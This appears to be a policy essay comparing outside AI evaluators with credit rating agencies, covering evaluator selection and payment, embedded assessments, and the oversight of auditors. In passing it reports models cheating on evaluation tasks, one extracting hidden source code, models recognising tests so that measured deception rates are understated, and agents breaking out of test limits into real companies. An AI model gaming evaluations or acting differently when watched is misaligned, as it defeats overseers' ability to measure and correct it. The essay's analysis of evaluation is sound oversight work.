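The scoring rule can matter as much as the test. METR's estimate of GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon depended so heavily on how it counted cheating that two evaluators with identical records of the model's work could have published figures that differed by a factor of 24. If both had followed METR's usual rule, they would have agreed, but only because they counted cheating the same way.

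The clearest public disagreements are between an evaluator and a developer. SecureBio's harder virology test separated two models that had tied on OpenAI's version, and METR noticed misbehaviour in Claude Opus 4.6 that Anthropic's tests had missed. Outside evaluators have fewer chances to disagree with one another because they tend to specialise. Apollo looks for deception and SecureBio for biological risks, so favourable reports from both would cover two different questions, whereas Moody's and S&P both judged the safety of the same bond. The GPT-5.5 hacking tests by Irregular, CAISI and UK AISI came closer to three opinions on one subject.

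Evaluators of different developers can also depend on the same testing firm. In 2026, models from Meta and Google reached real companies during tests that Irregular ran, and OpenAI's models exceeded the intended limits in other Irregular tests. A flaw in one firm's setup can therefore affect what several developers learn about their models.

Relying on the same setup is different from relying on the same developer's data. If Irregular's setup were faulty, the results for several models would be wrong, but another evaluator with its own setup could expose the fault. If OpenAI gave a false account of how it trained one model, every evaluator who relied on that account would be wrong about that model, even if their setups differed. Developers and evaluators also have good reason to notice when a model reaches a real company, but a fault that only made a model look weaker would attract less attention.

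The similarity of methods among rating agencies applies in part to AI evaluators, whose methods may become more alike. Common standards would make evaluators easier to compare, but they would also remove some of the variety that lets one evaluator catch another's mistake.

### Choosing and paying the evaluator

Developers choose most of their outside evaluators, as arrangers chose agencies. *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (2024) warns that a developer may give the public an unjustified view of a model's risks by picking auditors from a narrow group or picking especially favourable ones. It recommends giving early access to auditors the developer did not select.

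The rating agencies earned much of their income from arrangers, while METR relies mainly on donations and the government institutes rely on public money. But OpenAI offers to pay its assessors, and Tech Policy Press reports that many assessors are small and could become financially dependent on the companies they evaluate.

Even an unpaid evaluator depends on the developer for access. METR could not do much of its work without access to the next model before release. Brundage and colleagues think evaluators may feel implicit pressure to avoid findings that could lead a developer to withdraw access. They do not show that any evaluator has avoided such findings, and METR has kept working with Anthropic after publicly disagreeing with it. But readers see reports only from evaluators who received access, so they cannot tell whether a harsher evaluator has lost it.

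In one respect, AI developers have more power over outside evaluators than arrangers had over rating agencies. An arranger who dropped Moody's still needed a triple-A rating from another agency, because regulations and investors' mandates required it. Many AI developers can release a model with no outside evaluation. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI asks its signatories to undergo outside evaluations if they can find qualified assessors, but signing is voluntary and Meta has not signed.

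Readers would also struggle to detect developers shopping for favorable evaluators. According to Brundage and colleagues, Google DeepMind often mentions outside testers without naming them, so readers cannot tell whether one has dropped out. OpenAI names many of its evaluators, but its contracts give it a say over what they publish.

Stein and colleagues expect auditors chosen by the company to be lenient in order to win the next contract, and auditors appointed by a public body to compete on quality. These are idealised types drawn from earlier research on auditing, not from measurements of AI auditors. Under several proposals, developers would no longer choose their own evaluators. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026), for example, proposes that an administrator select and assign the verifiers and pay them from a separate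 fund.

### Building a model for a known test

Arrangers knew the agencies' criteria and built bonds that barely met them. The clearest AI counterpart comes from Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard that ranks models by asking people which of two answers they prefer. Dave and colleagues cite Meta's private testing of 27 model variants there. A developer who tests many variants and publishes the best score will tend to overstate the model's quality, even if every vote is honest.

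If the 27 variants are equally good and each score has a random error with a standard deviation of 10 points, the best score will be about 20 points too high on average. Real variants differ in quality, so part of a high score may be deserved, but the reader cannot tell how much. Arrangers got a similar advantage by asking several agencies about one bond, whereas the developer submits several variants to one evaluator and chooses among the results.

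Keeping a test secret helps only if the test measures the right thing. Dave and colleagues explored this with a simulation of AI companies, customers, funders and a regulator, in which a score is a weighted sum of a model's abilities. Suppose, in a simplified version, that a model scores 0.8 on reasoning and 0.5 on safety, and that its users need a mix of 40% reasoning and 60% safety:

| Test | Weight on reasoning | Weight on safety | Score | Value to users | Gap |
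|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public | 70% | 30% | 0.71 | 0.62 | 0.09 |
| Hidden, balanced | 50% | 50% | 0.65 | 0.62 | 0.03 |
| Hidden, mostly reasoning | 90% | 10% | 0.77 | 0.62 | 0.15 |

In the full simulation, moving from public to hidden tests narrowed the gap on most benchmarks and widened it on a few. Dave and colleagues could predict about 97% of the variation in this effect from the companies' initial abilities and spending plans, so the result comes mostly from the assumptions. The simulation shows how a hidden test could mislead but doesn't estimate how often that happens. Dave and colleagues also compare an evaluator captured by a developer to the issuer-pays agencies before 2008, but the effect of capture on market concentration in their simulation was too small to establish.

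Developers want high scores on leaderboards, but on tests of dangerous abilities a low score is usually more convenient for them. A developer could get a low score by training the model to refuse, or by training away an ability that a user could easily restore. METR asks developers about this in its checklist, but it usually cannot check their answers independently.

Evaluators who write their own tasks, as METR does, make it harder for developers to build a model for the test. But they usually have to run those tasks on the developer's servers, and Brundage and colleagues report that companies often decline to guarantee that they will not train on evaluation data. A test may therefore be less private the second time an evaluator uses it. A model can also exploit a test that its developer has never seen, as GPT-5.6 Sol did when it extracted the hidden source code in one of METR's tasks.

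There is good evidence that developers have tuned models to score well on public leaderboards, but no similar evidence that they have tuned models to pass outside safety tests. Outside evaluators also rely on private tests, which makes such tuning harder.

### Do readers treat agreement as confirmation?

Investors accepted slightly less interest on triple-A CDO tranches that both Moody's and S&P had rated. No comparable evidence shows what customers or investors would pay for a second AI evaluation. It is also harder to tell whether two AI evaluations agree. Two triple-A ratings match exactly, whereas METR gave three estimates of GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon and warned that none was robust.

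Warnings may not stop readers from relying too heavily on an evaluation. METR tells readers not to rely on its GPT-5.6 Sol evaluation as formal oversight, but S&P also said a triple-A rating was not a guarantee. Financial auditors have a similar problem, which Brundage and colleagues call an "expectations gap". The public tends to believe an audit rules out fraud, while the auditor promises only reasonable assurance. A reader of a system card that names four outside evaluators could likewise overestimate what their work rules out, especially if each had tested something different.

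This feature does not clearly apply yet. It could if a certificate acquired legal value, as ratings did when regulators tied capital rules to them. According to Weil, Connecticut has created a pilot in which certification by an approved verifier would help a company in court. CIO Dive reports that in September 2026 California's governor signed SB 813, which sets out how verifiers can assess AI models for compliance with state law, and AB 1405, which creates a registry of AI auditors. The Dispatch had already compared the private bodies in SB 813 to rating agencies and asked whether anyone could trust them.

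### Few outcomes and models that recognise tests

Defaults eventually show how accurate ratings were. Economists could test the agencies' standards on thousands of mortgage deals, and investors could see missed payments every month. AI evaluations are harder to check this way because the catastrophes that evaluators worry about are rare or have never happened, and there are far fewer models than bonds.

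METR lists fifteen evaluations from 2023 to 2026. Even if it had judged all fifteen models safe and none had led to a catastrophe, those good outcomes could reflect luck as well as sound evaluation. If each model had carried a 10% chance of catastrophe, there would still have been about a one in five chance that none of them led to one. With an 18% risk per model, that chance would have been about 5% (0.82 to the fifteenth power).

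Some predictions by AI evaluators are easier to check than others. Once a developer releases a model, anyone can test its abilities, and a report that understated its hacking ability might look wrong within weeks. Incidents also provide some evidence, as missed mortgage payments did before bonds failed. But a developer may update the model, its tools or its safeguards without asking anyone to repeat the evaluation, and a later incident is then weaker evidence of whether the original verdict was right.

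A model may also behave differently when it recognises a test. Mortgage ratings had no equivalent, because borrowers did not repay more reliably when analysts were rating their loans. This could mislead several evaluators at once, even if they shared no tools and used no information from the developer, because the error would come from the model they were all testing.

Measurements from 2026 show that models often recognize some tests as tests. Apollo saw signs of this in 52% of its GPT-5.5 samples. In UK AISI's study, models found the sabotage scenarios, but not the ordinary coding tasks, more test-like than real use. METR observed "substantial situational awareness" in GPT-5.6 Sol but published no rate.

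These findings come from different models and methods, so they cannot be combined into a general rate. UK AISI's result is the most worrying of the three because it suggests that models may be most suspicious in the scenarios where evaluators most need to surprise them.

A model can recognise a test without changing its behaviour. GPT-5.5 still answered correctly in Apollo's experiment. In a worse case, suppose a model deceives users in 10% of real conversations of a certain kind, but recognises 52% of test conversations and never deceives anyone in those. An evaluator would then measure a deception rate of 48% × 10%, or 4.8%.

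With 1,000 test conversations, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 3.5% to 6.1%. A second evaluator testing another 1,000 would probably get a similar result, and the combined interval would narrow to 3.9–5.7%. More evaluators would make everyone more certain of an estimate that is less than half the true figure.

An evaluator who can read the model's reasoning could exclude the conversations in which it mentions a test. In the example, the remaining conversations would show the correct rate, 10%. This works only if the model writes down its suspicions and the remaining conversations are typical of real use. The evaluator also needs access to the reasoning, which the developer controls and UK AISI did not have for GPT-5, and some assurance that training has not taught the model to write harmless-looking reasoning.

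A more direct check would compare the model's behaviour in tests with its behaviour in real use. If only the developer can run the model, the developer also holds the records of that use.

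## Did the rating reforms work, and what do they suggest for AI evaluation?

After the 2008 crisis, American lawmakers and regulators changed most of the rules around mortgage ratings but still let the arranger choose and pay the agency. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 required the SEC to examine every registered agency each year and told federal regulators to stop relying on ratings in their own rules. The SEC also wrote rules on who could see the data behind a structured bond and who had to disclose checks on it. These reforms have a much longer record than comparable measures for AI evaluators, which are mostly less than a year old.

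| Reform | Dependence it targeted | What happened | Nearest AI measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal data access | Only hired agencies saw the arranger's data | Access widened; little sign of rival ratings | Minimum terms for outside evaluations (AEF-1) |
| Disclosure of due diligence | Arrangers kept bad findings to themselves | Findings become public if a check takes place | Evaluators who work inside the developer |
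| Loan-level disclosure | Investors relied on the agencies' summary | Covers public offerings, not private sales | Published evaluation reports |
| Ratings removed from regulation | Buyers needed the letter grade | Federal rules changed; insurers still use ratings | State laws on AI auditors |
| A board that assigns agencies | Arrangers chose their own raters | The SEC studied the idea and did not adopt it | Proposals for pooled funds and assigned verifiers |

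### The same data for every agency

Before the reforms, an agency that the arranger had not hired usually could not rate a deal, because it had no loan data. The SEC amended its Rule 17g-5 to change this. As the SEC describes the amended rule, the hired agency keeps a password-protected website listing every structured product it has started to rate. Each entry gives the address of a second website, where the arranger simultaneously posts everything it gives the hired agency. Other registered agencies can read both sites free of charge. Chapman and Cutler's *Overview of Rule 17g-5*, a law firm's guide, describes the aim as encouraging unsolicited ratings, meaning ratings that nobody has ordered. An agency that an arranger had dropped for being too strict could still publish its opinion.

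The SEC's first proposal would have opened the data to others as well, including academics, who the SEC said might use it for independent analysis. The final rule restricted access to registered agencies, which also hoped the same arrangers would hire them next time.

The rule equalised access. Kevin Duignan, head of structured finance at Fitch, said in 2013 that "information arbitrage has been eliminated" among the agencies (Inside Mortgage Finance, *Securitization Players Endorse Unsolicited Rating Requirement, Differ on Specifics*, 2013). It is much less clear that the rule produced rival ratings. A public count is hard to find, and in a 2024 filing, fourteen years after the programme began, the SEC still described the benefit as the "potential issuance" of unsolicited ratings. *Will 10 Years of Scrutiny and COVID-19 Market Fallout Affect Rule 17g-5?*, a review by the software vendor Intralinks,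 notes that people doubted the rule from the beginning.

An unhired agency would earn nothing for its analysis, and it might annoy an arranger whose next deal it wanted. The SEC argues that the rule may still make it harder for arrangers to pressure the hired agency. The hired agency might also be more careful if it knew that rivals could read the same data. But Fitch's unsolicited dissent on the first CPDO in 2006 did little to deter buyers.

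Even many unsolicited ratings would not have dealt with false loan data, because the rule gives every agency the same file. The earlier example of 10,000 invented pools gives an idea of how much checking the data would help. The right-hand column again assumes that 150 of the 1,000 unsound pools have false data that fools every agency. Where there is a check, it is assumed to catch all the false data, and the agencies then misjudge those pools as rarely as the other unsound ones. Each percentage is the chance that a pool with the required approvals is unsound.

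| Arrangement | All data accurate | False data in 150 unsound pools |
|---|---|---|
| Arranger asks three agencies and publishes two approvals | 1.14% | 1.73% |
| A board picks two agencies | 0.44% | 1.67% |
| All three opinions are public and all three approve | 0.09% | 1.64% |
| Arranger asks three and publishes two, but somebody checks the data | 1.14% | 0.11% |
| A board picks two, and somebody checks the data | 0.44% | 0.04% |

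Publishing the third opinion removes more than nine-tenths of the risk when the data are accurate, and checking the data then achieves nothing. If some of the data are false, publishing the third opinion barely helps, while checking the data removes most of the risk even if the arranger keeps shopping for ratings. The exact figures depend on the invented 150, but choosing the rater independently and verifying the data correct different faults, so neither can replace the other.

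AI evaluators do not have equal access yet. The AI Evaluator Forum's voluntary standard, AEF-1, sets minimum conditions for outside evaluations and asks evaluators to disclose conflicts of interest. Minimum conditions like these would have helped with GPT-5, whose reasoning METR could read but UK AISI could not. Such conditions would not make the developer's records more accurate.

The terms still vary a great deal. On 16 November 2026 OpenAI announced that four organisations would work inside the company:

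| Assessor | Subject | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developer, and whether safeguards would notice | Six people for four months |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run (training by reward), and later its monitoring | Sets its own priorities within agreed access |
| Transluce | The quality of OpenAI's own tests for deception, manipulation and cheating on tasks | Six weeks on site |
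| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Reports mainly to OpenAI's researchers |

Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) criticises OpenAI for setting different terms for each assessor. Some of the variety makes sense, since the four are studying different things and would be more likely to make the same mistake if they all had the same assignment. But no assessor can repeat another's work.

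Two of the assignments also draw on the same kind of record. OpenAI will give METR its monitoring records for the training run and give Apollo the behaviour its monitors have flagged, so if the monitors miss a kind of misbehaviour, neither set of records will contain it. But OpenAI has asked METR to look for failures that its monitors missed, and METR may also sample the model's raw attempts at training tasks. Apollo may run its own tests. By contrast, a rating agency with access to the website under Rule 17g-5 had only the arranger's version of the loans.

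### Checking the file

In August 2014 the SEC adopted rules for rating agencies and for the issuers and underwriters of asset-backed securities. An issuer or underwriter that hires an outside firm to check the loans behind a rated deal must now publish the firm's findings before selling the bonds. The firm signs a statement of what it checked and how, and the rating agency publishes that statement with its rating. Before 2008, issuers and underwriters kept such findings to themselves.

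The disclosure rule covers outside reviews but does not require them, so an arranger who commissions none for a private deal has no findings to publish. The reform therefore works best where investors insist on a review, which they are most likely to do after a crisis, when they are already suspicious.

The SEC also required arrangers to publish standardized data on every loan in a public mortgage bond offering. Arrangers can avoid this by selling the bonds privately to large institutions, and since the crisis they have sold in this way nearly all new mortgage bonds that lack a government guarantee. Loan-level data alone would not have been enough anyway, because the data investors could buy before 2008 left out many second mortgages.

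The closest AI equivalent of due diligence is embedded evaluation, in which outsiders work inside the company and examine how it builds its models. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, pledged to give outside evaluators access like an employee's, and Sam Altman of OpenAI promised the same. Anthropic reported in *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) that it had begun to give such access to a team from METR, which will publish the results of its risk assessments. Anthropic argues that it cannot publish all the relevant information, because some of it would help criminals or competitors, so it shows the information to evaluators and lets them publish their conclusions.

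The first phase of OpenAI's programme, a pilot, appears much more restrictive than the access Altman had promised, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). METR proposed in October that evaluators should ideally have access to code and infrastructure comparable to that of an employee working on similar questions. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that METR's assessment would be less expansive than this. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the programme, since no law required it, but concludes that it does not meet Altman's pledge. He thinks it may plausibly meet the weaker commitment OpenAI made at the White House.

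Even so, the new access goes well beyond a questionnaire. Apollo will assess four claims: that training did not reward models for subverting their developer, that strong tests do not bring out such behaviour, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that a model's reasoning would reveal it. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes this approach, in which evaluators try to verify or falsify a developer's specific safety claims. For the first claim, OpenAI will provide relevant training data and records of how it intervened in training. An evaluator who had to accept OpenAI's written answer about this in 2025 could now check it against some of the evidence, as an auditor can check a loan tape against the loan file.

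OpenAI still controls what evidence its outside evaluators can use. According to Mother Jones, OpenAI can withhold information from Apollo on grounds of technical infeasibility, security or intellectual property, and it chooses which employees Apollo may interview. Transluce can use only the models, documents and researchers that OpenAI has approved in advance.

It matters who picks the employees. Suppose 100 people work on a model and five of them know about an incident that never reached the official records. If Apollo picked ten people at random, it would have a 42% chance of including at least one of the five. With thirty people, the chance would be 84%. If the company picks the ten, the chance can't be calculated this way, even if the company acts in good faith, because managers who don't know about the incident have no reason to send the people who do.

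Employees must also be willing to talk to evaluators. In October OpenAI dismissed three employees for what it called violations of its policies on sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). Balesni wrote that former colleagues were now afraid to speak. OpenAI disputes his account, and the public facts do not settle who is right. But even if he is wrong, evaluators who depend on interviews have a problem if employees believe him.

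Under their publication terms, OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence for its conclusions, but not because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may publish what an OpenAI employee told it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it some other way. If OpenAI refuses to confirm, Apollo may say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls this kind of openness about limits an essential part of the agreement. Rating agencies lacked such a provision, and their general notices did not tell investors what a particular arranger had declined to provide.

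Time may limit evaluators more than access does. After OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026, two METR employees and a researcher from another nonprofit investigated. They had six days on site in total and so much material that they had AI agents do much of the analysis. They acknowledged that the agents had much worse judgement than human researchers, and one investigator, Ryan Greenblatt, said the agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or hard to understand. If evaluators at several companies come to depend on similar agents to read the evidence, the agents could lead them to make the same mistakes.

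### When the law needs the opinion

Dodd-Frank also tried to reduce the demand for ratings. Federal bank regulators, for example, stopped using letter grades to set the capital that banks hold against securitizations and adopted a formula based on the loans and the cushion. But state insurance regulators kept using ratings to decide how much capital an insurer needs for each bond.

This has become important as insurers have moved into private credit, meaning loans that companies arrange directly with investors instead of selling bonds to the public. Insurers often use private ratings for these investments. An agency gives a private rating only to the issuer or to a chosen group of investors. SEC staff (2025) reported, from examinations carried out in 2024, that small and medium-sized agencies issue over 80% of the private ratings on insurers' investments, and that Egan-Jones and KBRA issue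 the majority. *Private Ratings in Focus as Private Credit Market Grows* (2025), from the Structured Finance Association, a trade body, lists the attractions of private ratings as confidentiality, usefulness for regulation and flexible structures.

A private rating has legal value but gets no public scrutiny. Nobody outside the deal can compare it with another agency's view, and economists cannot easily collect private ratings to test them against later losses. In October 2025 the Bank for International Settlements, an organisation owned by central banks, warned that ratings of private loans might be systematically inflated.

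The agencies that issue private ratings dispute this. KBRA reports that it uses the same methods, processes and staff for private and public ratings, and that its private ratings of structured products have been more stable over their lifetime, scoring 97.7% on its stability measure against 96% for public ones. If the methods and staff are the same, a private rating need not be worse than a public one. But stability is weak evidence of accuracy, since the subprime ratings were also stable before July 2007 despite being inaccurate.

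The insurance regulators and the SEC had also each left it to others to judge the quality of ratings. The National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC), through which state regulators coordinate, accepted ratings from agencies registered with the SEC and applied no other criteria. But federal law forbids the SEC to regulate the substance of ratings or the agencies' methods, and the SEC's staff state that registration is not a "seal of approval". In late 2024 the NAIC recognised that its approach might lead to "blind reliance" on ratings and sought proposals for a programme to assess the agencies. That August, it had already approved a process for deciding whether a particular rating is a reasonable assessment of a bond's risk.

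AI law could develop in the same way. Being listed in the registry of AI auditors under California's AB 1405 is not evidence that a company's audits are good. If an insurer, a court or another state later treats registration as proof of competence, it will repeat the NAIC's mistake. Doing so is more tempting when an audit has legal value, as a certificate would under Connecticut's pilot. Illinois's SB 315, which provides for audits of AI developers, raises the related question of who will judge whether an audit was good enough to count.

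The White House accord of 29 September 2026 avoids this problem because it is voluntary. Its signatories, including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, agreed to work with an independent external auditor or evaluator. A favourable report gives a developer no legal advantage, so it has less reason to look for a lenient auditor, but it is also free to choose a narrow audit or to stop having audits. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI presents its four assessments as support for its commitments under the accord, and that California had sued the company that week over 80 alleged incidents of "loss of control". A company under that pressure has reasons to welcome outside evaluators, but those reasons may not last once the pressure eases.

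Private ratings also suggest caution about restricting who can read an AI audit. Brundage and colleagues recommend standardised reports, with summaries or redacted versions for the public and full versions for boards, executives and in some cases regulators. This is a sensible way to protect secrets, but if the public version contained only a verdict, outsiders could not compare two evaluators' methods or notice that both relied on the same document.

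### Choosing the examiner

The reform that would have most directly limited arrangers' power to choose their rating agencies never took effect. In 2010 Senator Al Franken proposed that a board assign an agency to rate each new structured product. The arranger would still pay for the rating and could buy additional ones, but would no longer pick the first agency. The Senate approved the idea, but the final Dodd-Frank Act sent it to the SEC for study. The SEC asked for public comments in May 2011 and delivered its report to Congress in December 2012, according to the list in its *Office of Credit Ratings Reports and Studies*. The SEC did not adopt the plan, and arrangers still choose their agencies.

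Defenders of issuer-pays have serious arguments. When the issuer pays, every investor can read the rating for free, including small investors who would never buy a subscription. Investors also have conflicts of interest. An insurer that wants to buy a high-yielding bond benefits from a high rating because it then needs less capital, and the growth of private ratings among insurers makes this a practical concern. Defenders also fear that an agency with guaranteed assignments would have little reason to improve its methods. Finally, issuers also pay for corporate bond ratings, which held up much better than mortgage bond ratings.

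These arguments are stronger against a return to subscriptions than against a board, because under Franken's plan the issuer would still have paid and the public could still have read the rating. Only the worry about guaranteed work applies to the board, and how serious it is would depend on how the board assigned deals. A board that gave more deals to agencies with accurate records would reward better methods, though with triple-A bonds it could take decades to learn which agencies were accurate.

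AI developers still choose their evaluators, which raises the same questions about money that rating agencies faced. Besides METR and SecureBio, Anthropic has engaged the consulting firm Accenture. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic will pay Accenture directly for the work and that the two companies have run a joint business group under a partnership announced in December 2025. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant commercial business with the companies they assess.

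Anthropic's criteria bar evaluators from holding equity in the company they evaluate or depending on it financially or operationally. Accenture is large enough that it may well meet them. But a firm can value a client's goodwill without depending on its money, and Arthur Andersen's consulting income from Enron shows why an auditor's other business with a client matters. Anthropic acknowledges that the industry has not settled standards for funding, and it is discussing pilots in which nonprofits would use their own money.

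Goodfire's position at OpenAI is also unusual. Mowshowitz cites a report by The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire refused. The refusal suggests some independence, but OpenAI describes its own researchers as the main audience for Goodfire's findings, and Mowshowitz thinks the arrangement looks like contract work. Goodfire may find and fix real problems, but counting it as a fourth independent opinion would overstate the evidence.

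Brundage and colleagues want evaluators to disclose financial relationships and observe a waiting period when they move between auditing and industry. They also propose standard contract terms, so that a developer cannot shop for an auditor who accepts easier ones. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* includes protocols on conflict disclosures and waiting periods, so developers have begun to adopt parts of this. Disclosure is the easiest part for developers to accept, because a developer can disclose that it selected and paid an evaluator and keep doing both.

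A writer in Tech Policy Press proposes that AI companies pay into a common assessment fund, which the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, would help start. An evaluator paid from the fund would depend less on any single developer. But if the contributing companies also control the fund, evaluators might still avoid offending them as a group. The proposal to have a separate administrator assign and pay verifiers is closer to Franken's board, and no developer or government has implemented it. Congress declined to impose such a board even after mortgage ratings had failed at great cost, so AI developers will probably not accept one voluntarily.

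### Who examines the examiners?

The SEC's annual examinations are the best evidence of whether the agencies changed their behaviour. In 2013, one large agency and five smaller ones had not followed their own methods, and four smaller ones had failed to separate analysis from business, according to Carrier Management (2013). 24/7 Wall St.'s *SEC Issues Annual Report on Credit Rating Agencies* (2015) reports that the agencies understood their obligations better and that some smaller ones were gaining market share in asset-backed ratings. ThinkAdvisor's *SEC Credit Ratings Exam Report Details Compliance Snafus* (2018) reports that SEC staff again saw better procedures and again found agencies that departed from their own criteria.

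In the 2024 examinations, SEC staff found apparent breaches at eight of the ten registered agencies. These are the staff's conclusions, not court findings, and some concern minor matters such as directors who used personal email accounts. Others resemble the problems from before the crisis:

- A large agency and a medium-sized one kept no record of why their rating of an asset-backed security differed materially from the rating that the model implied.
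- A medium-sized agency failed to apply all the relevant methods to one company and did not notice for about five years, although several committees had reviewed the rating.
- At a small agency, a senior employee who took part in sales told an analyst that certain ratings needed action, and a committee then met at short notice to act on them.
- An analyst at a large agency voted on the rating of a company whose securities the analyst owned. The agency reported this itself and eventually dismissed the analyst.

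In 2008 SEC staff had also found that agencies did not always record why they departed from their models. Rules now require agencies to keep this record, and examiners check for it every year. The reforms seem to have made misconduct easier to find without eliminating it. The number of agencies with findings does not measure whether ratings became more accurate, because an agency can keep excellent records of a bad method.

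The law prevents examiners from pursuing that second question. In 2006, S&P assumed a correlation of 0.4 between mortgage securities. Under the present rules, an examiner could have checked whether S&P used that figure consistently and recorded every exception, but could not have objected that the true figure was probably twice as high. There is a case for this restriction, since a regulator that approved models might push every agency toward the same one, and investors might treat its approval as a guarantee. But it leaves nobody at the SEC with the job of noticing the kind of mistake that did the most damage to CDO ratings.

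Brundage and colleagues propose a stronger overseer for AI, an "auditor of auditors" modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which inspects the work of American financial auditors. The overseer could withdraw an auditor's accreditation, and the government would approve its standards. They also recommend that an audit's findings lapse automatically when the facts behind them change, such as when the developer updates the model. The SEC's findings suggest that such a rule would need enforcement, since one small rating agency kept a rating in place despite not receiving the required financial information for three quarters.

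AI auditors do not yet have an overseer of this kind, and how much one would help would depend on its powers. An overseer with the SEC's limits could check whether METR followed its published rule for counting cheating when it evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol. It could not question whether the rule was right, even though METR's estimate depended heavily on it.
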